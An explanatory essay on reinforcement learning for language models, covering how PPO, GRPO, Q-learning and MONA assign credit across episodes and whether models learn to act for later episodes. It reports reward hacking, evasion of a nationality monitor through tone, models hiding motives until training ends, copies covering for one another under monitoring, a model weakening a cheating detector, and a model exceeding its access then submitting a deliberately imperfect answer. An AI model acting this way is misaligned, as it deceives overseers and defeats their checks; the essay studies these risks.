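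A third option is to wait for the response and include it in the return, but the return may then need to cover many episodes. Suppose a customer's trust is a number between 0 and 1 that moves a tenth of the way towards 1 whenever the agent cooperates and a tenth of the way towards 0 whenever it defects. The agent's reward in each episode is the current level of trust, minus ½ if it cooperates. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ but raises the next episode's reward by 0.1, the one after by 0.09, and so on. These gains add up to 1 in the long run, but it takes seven later episodes for their total to exceed ½. A policy gradient whose return covered only the next two or three episodes would still train the agent to defect.

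## Language models trained by policy gradient

LaMer's return covers several attempts at a task, but language models usually learn from a return that covers only one. The model reads a prompt, writes a response and gets a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a right answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. The prompt is the starting state, and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. This set-up doesn't credit a token with reward from a different prompt.

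A model that writes software or browses the web may take hundreds of turns before it receives a reward, in which case the whole task is the episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay about the motives that training might produce, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. If a developer rewards a model for finishing a task and separately rewards it for admitting whether it cheated, the work and the confession are two episodes, even if they appear in one transcript. Several transcripts that share a reward are a single episode. This definition is close to Carlsmith's incentivized episode because both depend on what the updates respond to.

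### What PPO and GRPO compare

In PPO, a critic uses the text so far to estimate the reward the response will get, and the update depends on how the actual outcome compares with that estimate. The terminal mask stops the critic's calculation at the last token of the response. If γ and λ are both 1, the critic is only a baseline and PPO doesn't bootstrap. With a lower λ, PPO bootstraps between tokens of the same response. Without the mask, the calculation could include the value of the next prompt, but the response can't affect that prompt if it comes from a fixed dataset.

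GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both ½, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If an earlier response left a file on a shared disk that raises all four rewards by 0.3, the average also rises by 0.3 and the advantages stay the same. The inherited benefit therefore cancels in every group, whereas in REINFORCE it cancels only on average.

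The response that left the file gets no credit for the later improvement. If writing the file lowered that response's reward, GRPO makes writing such files less likely.

The benefit doesn't cancel if only some responses use it. If only the responses that open the file get the extra 0.3, GRPO trains the model to look for files left in earlier episodes, but still not to leave files for later ones.

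GRPO can even discourage a contribution that raises the contributor's own reward. Suppose eight otherwise equally good responses share an environment, and one gives up 0.1 to raise all eight rewards by 0.5. Its own reward rises by a net 0.4, so REINFORCE with a fixed baseline would reinforce the choice. But the other seven rewards end up 0.1 higher than the contributor's, and GRPO calculates advantages only from reward differences within the group. The contributor's advantage is therefore −√7, or about −2.65. Halving the 0.1 sacrifice wouldn't change this number, because the standard deviation would halve as well.

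Developers can prevent such interactions by giving each response its own isolated environment, but this isolation can fail. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages during an OpenAI evaluation in July. This doesn't show that the agents planned across episodes.

### Why Q-learning is rare at this scale

Park (2025) observes in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO dominate reinforcement learning for language models. One reason is that a language model can generate new responses quickly. Q-learning's main practical advantage, the ability to reuse old data, matters much more for a robot that needs months to collect experience.

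The other reason is bootstrapping. Each target in Q-learning contains an estimate that is somewhat wrong, and the errors accumulate as value moves back from the end of a task to its beginning. If every target were too high by 0.001 and γ were 1, the estimate 1,000 steps before the end would be too high by about 1, as much as the whole reward for a correct answer. Discounting limits this accumulation but also shrinks distant rewards. At γ = 0.999, a reward 10,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.00005.

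Park and his colleagues tested this on simulated robot and puzzle tasks, some of which took more than 1,000 steps. They trained on as many as a billion examples, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and chose data that contained enough information to solve every task. None of the standard methods solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below the best possible. Only methods that reduced the number of bootstrapped steps, such as multi-step targets, helped substantially.

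The same weakness would make it hard for a large Q-learner to plan across long episodes, even without a mask. The next episode's value would have to pass back through thousands of estimates before it could affect an early action. Q-learners can also come to cooperate because their estimates pool rewards from old policies, but this is less likely when training uses mostly fresh responses.

Park's observation describes the usual practice in 2025, but doesn't rule out exceptions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a language model by policy gradient alongside a second model that estimated values, and kept a buffer of eight trajectories. They also say that parts of their training procedure are proprietary. Outsiders often find it hard to establish which algorithm was used to train a commercial model, so there may be other exceptions.

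### Giving the self-play dilemma to a language model

Krueger has proposed running the self-play dilemma on language models to test whether they are consequence-blind, meaning that they don't choose outputs for their effect on the situations the models will face later. Pretraining seems likely to produce a consequence-blind model, because the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and its predictions don't change the text it has to predict next.

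The model might still fail the test because it has developed goals of its own, because it reasons that its past and future copies will choose as it does, or simply because it imitates the many people in its training text who plan ahead. Krueger would be most worried by a failure that imitation didn't explain. Researchers could look for such failures by describing the game in an invented language, or in some other form unlike anything in the training text, though it is hard to confirm that a prompt is unfamiliar enough.

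A more basic difficulty is that the dilemma tests learning algorithms, and a finished model has already done most of its learning. Krueger and colleagues' agents discovered the payoffs from their rewards, but a language model has to get its goal from another source. If the prompt explains the payoffs and asks for a high total, cooperation shows only that the model understood the request. Likewise, defection shows only that the model follows instructions if the prompt asks for the highest reward on the present step.

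Researchers could instead fine-tune the model on one-step rewards, but then they would mainly be testing the fine-tuning algorithm. A model trained with REINFORCE should learn to defect, by the earlier derivation. GRPO should give the same result if all the responses in a group inherit the same previous action. The reward from that action then cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and each response that cooperates scores ½ less than each one that defects.

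A model's existing values could confuse the test, because a model that values cooperation for its own sake could cooperate in the self-play dilemma without planning for the next step. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, in experiments with ordinary social dilemmas, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated most of the time even in the final round of a repeated game, when their choice could not affect later rounds. People typically cooperate in only 10–20% of final rounds. The models' written reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit, which suggests that they valued cooperation for its own sake.

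*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared seven families of language models in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. Traditional models cooperated consistently, while reasoning models cooperated less consistently or became less cooperative over time. Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which may have taught these models to defect. The difference could also arise because the two kinds of model deliberate by different amounts before acting.

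Two control games would make Krueger's test easier to interpret. In one, cooperating would still reduce the model's immediate reward by ½, but nobody would get the later point. In the other, a stranger would get it. A model that cooperated for its own later reward should defect in both games, whereas one that valued generosity would probably keep cooperating with the stranger.

### MONA and planning within an episode

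Even when the return covers only one task, a model can learn to give up reward on one step for reward on a later step. Developers usually want this, but it also lets the model learn multi-step reward hacks, which are strategies that earn high reward in ways the developer would reject. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to remove the incentive for such strategies.

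Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the whole discounted return, but MONA credits it with only two terms:

r₀ + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model can still make long-term plans, but it learns only those that look good to the overseer in advance. The same change of horizon works for both kinds of method. With a policy gradient, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded task into one-step episodes before computing the update. With a value table, they perform a single round of updates instead of letting value spread back from the end.

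In the first MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

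The MONA score did not reward thorough tests more than trivial ones, provided both were correct. MONA removed the advantage of trivial tests by leaving the code's reward out of the update for the test-writing step. Because MONA did not penalize trivial tests, the one-step reward might not have corrected a strong initial habit of writing them.

In the second experiment, the model summarized each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

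Ordinary training led the model well past 0.4. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more doubtful tone, which a monitor looking for references to nationality didn't detect. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the model's decisions. The MONA model reached roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still used tone. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, an example of how a model's starting habits can affect which strategy it finds.

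The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designer wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, at which point the camera would end the episode. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both for twice the reward. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but longer horizons also made the hack more likely. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the contrast between MONA and ordinary training in this environment. With learned approval in place of perfect approval, the agent still did not hack, and its main problem was learning too little.

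A model trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA finds an optimal policy when the approval comes from a perfect judge, but such a judge is rarely available. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider it enough to monitor for hacks and correct them.

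The approval must also not depend on what actually happens later, though it can depend on predictions of what will happen. Carlsmith draws this distinction between predicted and actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried giving each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model and basing the summary's reward on the copy's decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the reward depended on what the summary led to, even though each update covered only one step.

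Another experiment came closer to testing cooperation across episodes. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each valued the item more highly in half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained on the whole series to take turns winning at very low prices, and agents trained on one auction at a time to bid up to their limits. Both kinds ended up bidding to their limits. The agents trained on the whole series tried taking turns and earned more when they did, but they never kept it up. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. Including later rewards in the return evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy gradient will find a strategy that exploits them.

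### Motives that no update rewarded

Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee anything about the model's goals. A model could still pursue long plans because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. The same possibility came up in the gold-coin example, and it is more realistic for language models because they begin reinforcement learning with detailed knowledge of the world, including how developers train AI systems.

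A model may be motivated by reward itself, in which case it works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever its developer intended. An on-episode reward-seeker cares only about reward in the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker also cares about reward in other episodes, such as those of every copy running on the same weights. A beyond-episode reward-seeker could therefore sacrifice its own reward to help another copy, even though gradient updates never reinforced this behavior.

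Reward-seeking may not arise at all. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that under policy gradients, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network was probably representing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those representations and the habits connected to them. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people don't care about that above everything else.

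Turner contrasts this with value iteration, which computes a value for every state by repeatedly passing reward back from later states to earlier ones. A large reward on the other side of the world would eventually raise the value of setting off towards it, even if the agent had never wanted it. But this is guaranteed only if the algorithm considers every action, and a real agent can't try them all. The argument is another reason to suspect that value-based methods pursue distant rewards, though it applies much better to small tables than to large networks. Turner says he hasn't analysed how pretraining a language model first would change his argument.

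If a language model becomes a reward-seeker, its idea of itself may determine which rewards it cares about. Much of the text it learned from refers to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers often train a consistent character into every copy. A model that thinks of itself and its copies as one individual might count their rewards as its own. When episodes are isolated, it can't affect the other copies' rewards, so it earns the same as an on-episode reward-seeker and no update favours one over the other.

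Interactions between episodes would change this. Suppose a model cheats on a task and then gets a separate reward for an honest confession. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might conceal the cheating so that developers wouldn't fix the flaw it had exploited. It would then lose reward on the confession, and the update would make concealment less likely. Similarly, a model that spent part of a coding task preparing an advantage for later runs would put less effort into its own task, and a monitor might catch it. The change from one motive to the other may also be small, because both aim at reward and differ only in which episodes' reward counts.

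Isolating episodes prevents training from rewarding a model for sacrificing reward in one episode to benefit later ones, but it also prevents training from penalizing a model that would do so if it could. Training would penalize such a model if the developer added situations in which helping another copy lowers the model's own reward, and kept the later benefit out of the return.

That penalty could backfire with a model that understood its training. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might realize that helping its copies now would lead to updates that removed its motive, and wait until after training to help them. During training, it would then behave just like an on-episode reward-seeker. Developers might also select for such models by accident, since they discard models that misbehave visibly. But a model would need to develop the motive, understand the threat to it and hide it before training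 had corrected it. For this reason, present training seems more likely to produce on-episode reward-seekers, but only slightly so if its episodes hardly interact.

Redwood Research suggests using what it calls an honest test to tell the difference. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in a sealed environment. An on-episode reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, because it loses nothing if developers then decide not to release it. A model that cares about later episodes has a reason to hold back. The test depends on the model believing the offer, which it may not, especially if developers have trained it on similar tests.

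The difference also matters when one copy of a model monitors another. An on-episode reward-seeker gets its reward for accurate reports, so it has little reason to cover for the copy it is watching. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might protect that copy's reward even if that lowers its own.

### Reasoning about copies

A model that cares only about the current episode might still act for the benefit of later ones, depending on how it reasons about its copies. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. An agent that puts no weight on the next agent's reward will still refrain from pressing, even though pressing earns it a point, if it expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. Its predecessor probably made the same choice, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses and 0 if it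 refrains.

This is called superrational reasoning, which amounts to evidential reasoning applied to copies. Uncertainty about which episode it is can have a similar effect. If the button instead took 10 points from every agent after the thousandth episode, a short-sighted agent that didn't know its episode wouldn't press the button if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that it was one of those later agents.

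A commenter on that post argues that policy gradients train reward-seekers not to reason this way about prisoner's dilemmas. Whatever the predecessor did, pressing earns 1 more point, so the update makes pressing more likely. The commenter expects the opposite only if developers select among whole policies, as in population-based training. The argument depends on training including such dilemmas, because otherwise superrational reasoning never lowers reward. The commenter also thinks training may put little or no pressure on how a model reasons when it is uncertain which episode it is in.

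In GRPO, this pressure depends on at least one copy in the group defecting. Suppose each of eight copies can give up a little reward to help the whole group. If all eight do, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and nothing changes. If one copy defects by keeping that reward and the responses are otherwise equal, its advantage is about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38, so the update favours defecting. If each copy cooperates 99% of the time, about 8% of groups contain a defector. At 99.99%, fewer than one group in a thousand does, so a model that was already almost certain to cooperate could go on doing so for a long time.

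### Rewards from outside training

A reward-seeker might also respond to distant incentives, meaning rewards that someone other than the developer might provide, perhaps long after the episode. Redwood Research notes that a model might expect future AI systems to gain power and reward earlier models that helped them. It also imagines a model promising to reward the copy of itself that monitors it after the model takes over. Carlsmith describes a stranger version, in which a short-sighted model suspects that it is in a simulation run by a future AI that rewards it for cooperating.

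A model that only maximized expected reward might accept such offers. A promise of 10,000 points with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kept is worth 10 points on average, ten times the reward for a correct answer. The developer could make a competing offer, but a rival could always promise more.

There are reasons to doubt that a trained model would behave this way. Its updates come only from rewards received during training. If it gave up some of that reward because of a distant promise, the gradient would make this less likely, since the promised reward would not be counted in the update. The model's goal might also be narrower than reward in general, such as passing the tests it is given. But training corrects a response to distant promises only if the model acts on them during training, so a model that first received a credible offer after release could respond in ways that no update had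 shaped.

### What experiments show about reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to what it thinks a grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other learned the reverse. They then tested each copy on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

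They applied this to two checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that had included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards task completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoint was just easier to influence with documents. However, the trend varied in strength between tests, and safety training might have changed the results.

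Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results are evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument, because the late checkpoint changed its behaviour to match what it believed the grader rewarded. They don't show which episodes' rewards the checkpoint was pursuing. A model seeking reward on the present task would act the same way as one pleasing the grader now to protect some later goal, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish the two.

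A variation on their method might detect planning across episodes. One copy of a model could learn from documents that graders penalize a certain coding style but give later copies easier tasks after seeing it. Another copy could learn only about the penalty. If the first copy used the style more often than the second, it would be giving up reward in its own episode for reward in later ones. Testing both copies before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training had strengthened or weakened this tendency.

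There is weak evidence that other episodes can influence what a model does in the current one. Researchers deliberately trained a model to cheat for reward, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the instructions, although nobody would use the classifier on the task it was doing. This may have been an attempt to protect later cheating, but the model may also have learned to misbehave more generally.

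Giving up a high score doesn't prove that a model is planning beyond the current episode. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. If the model expected a penalty for getting caught on that same task, the lower score could have been its best way to earn reward within the episode.
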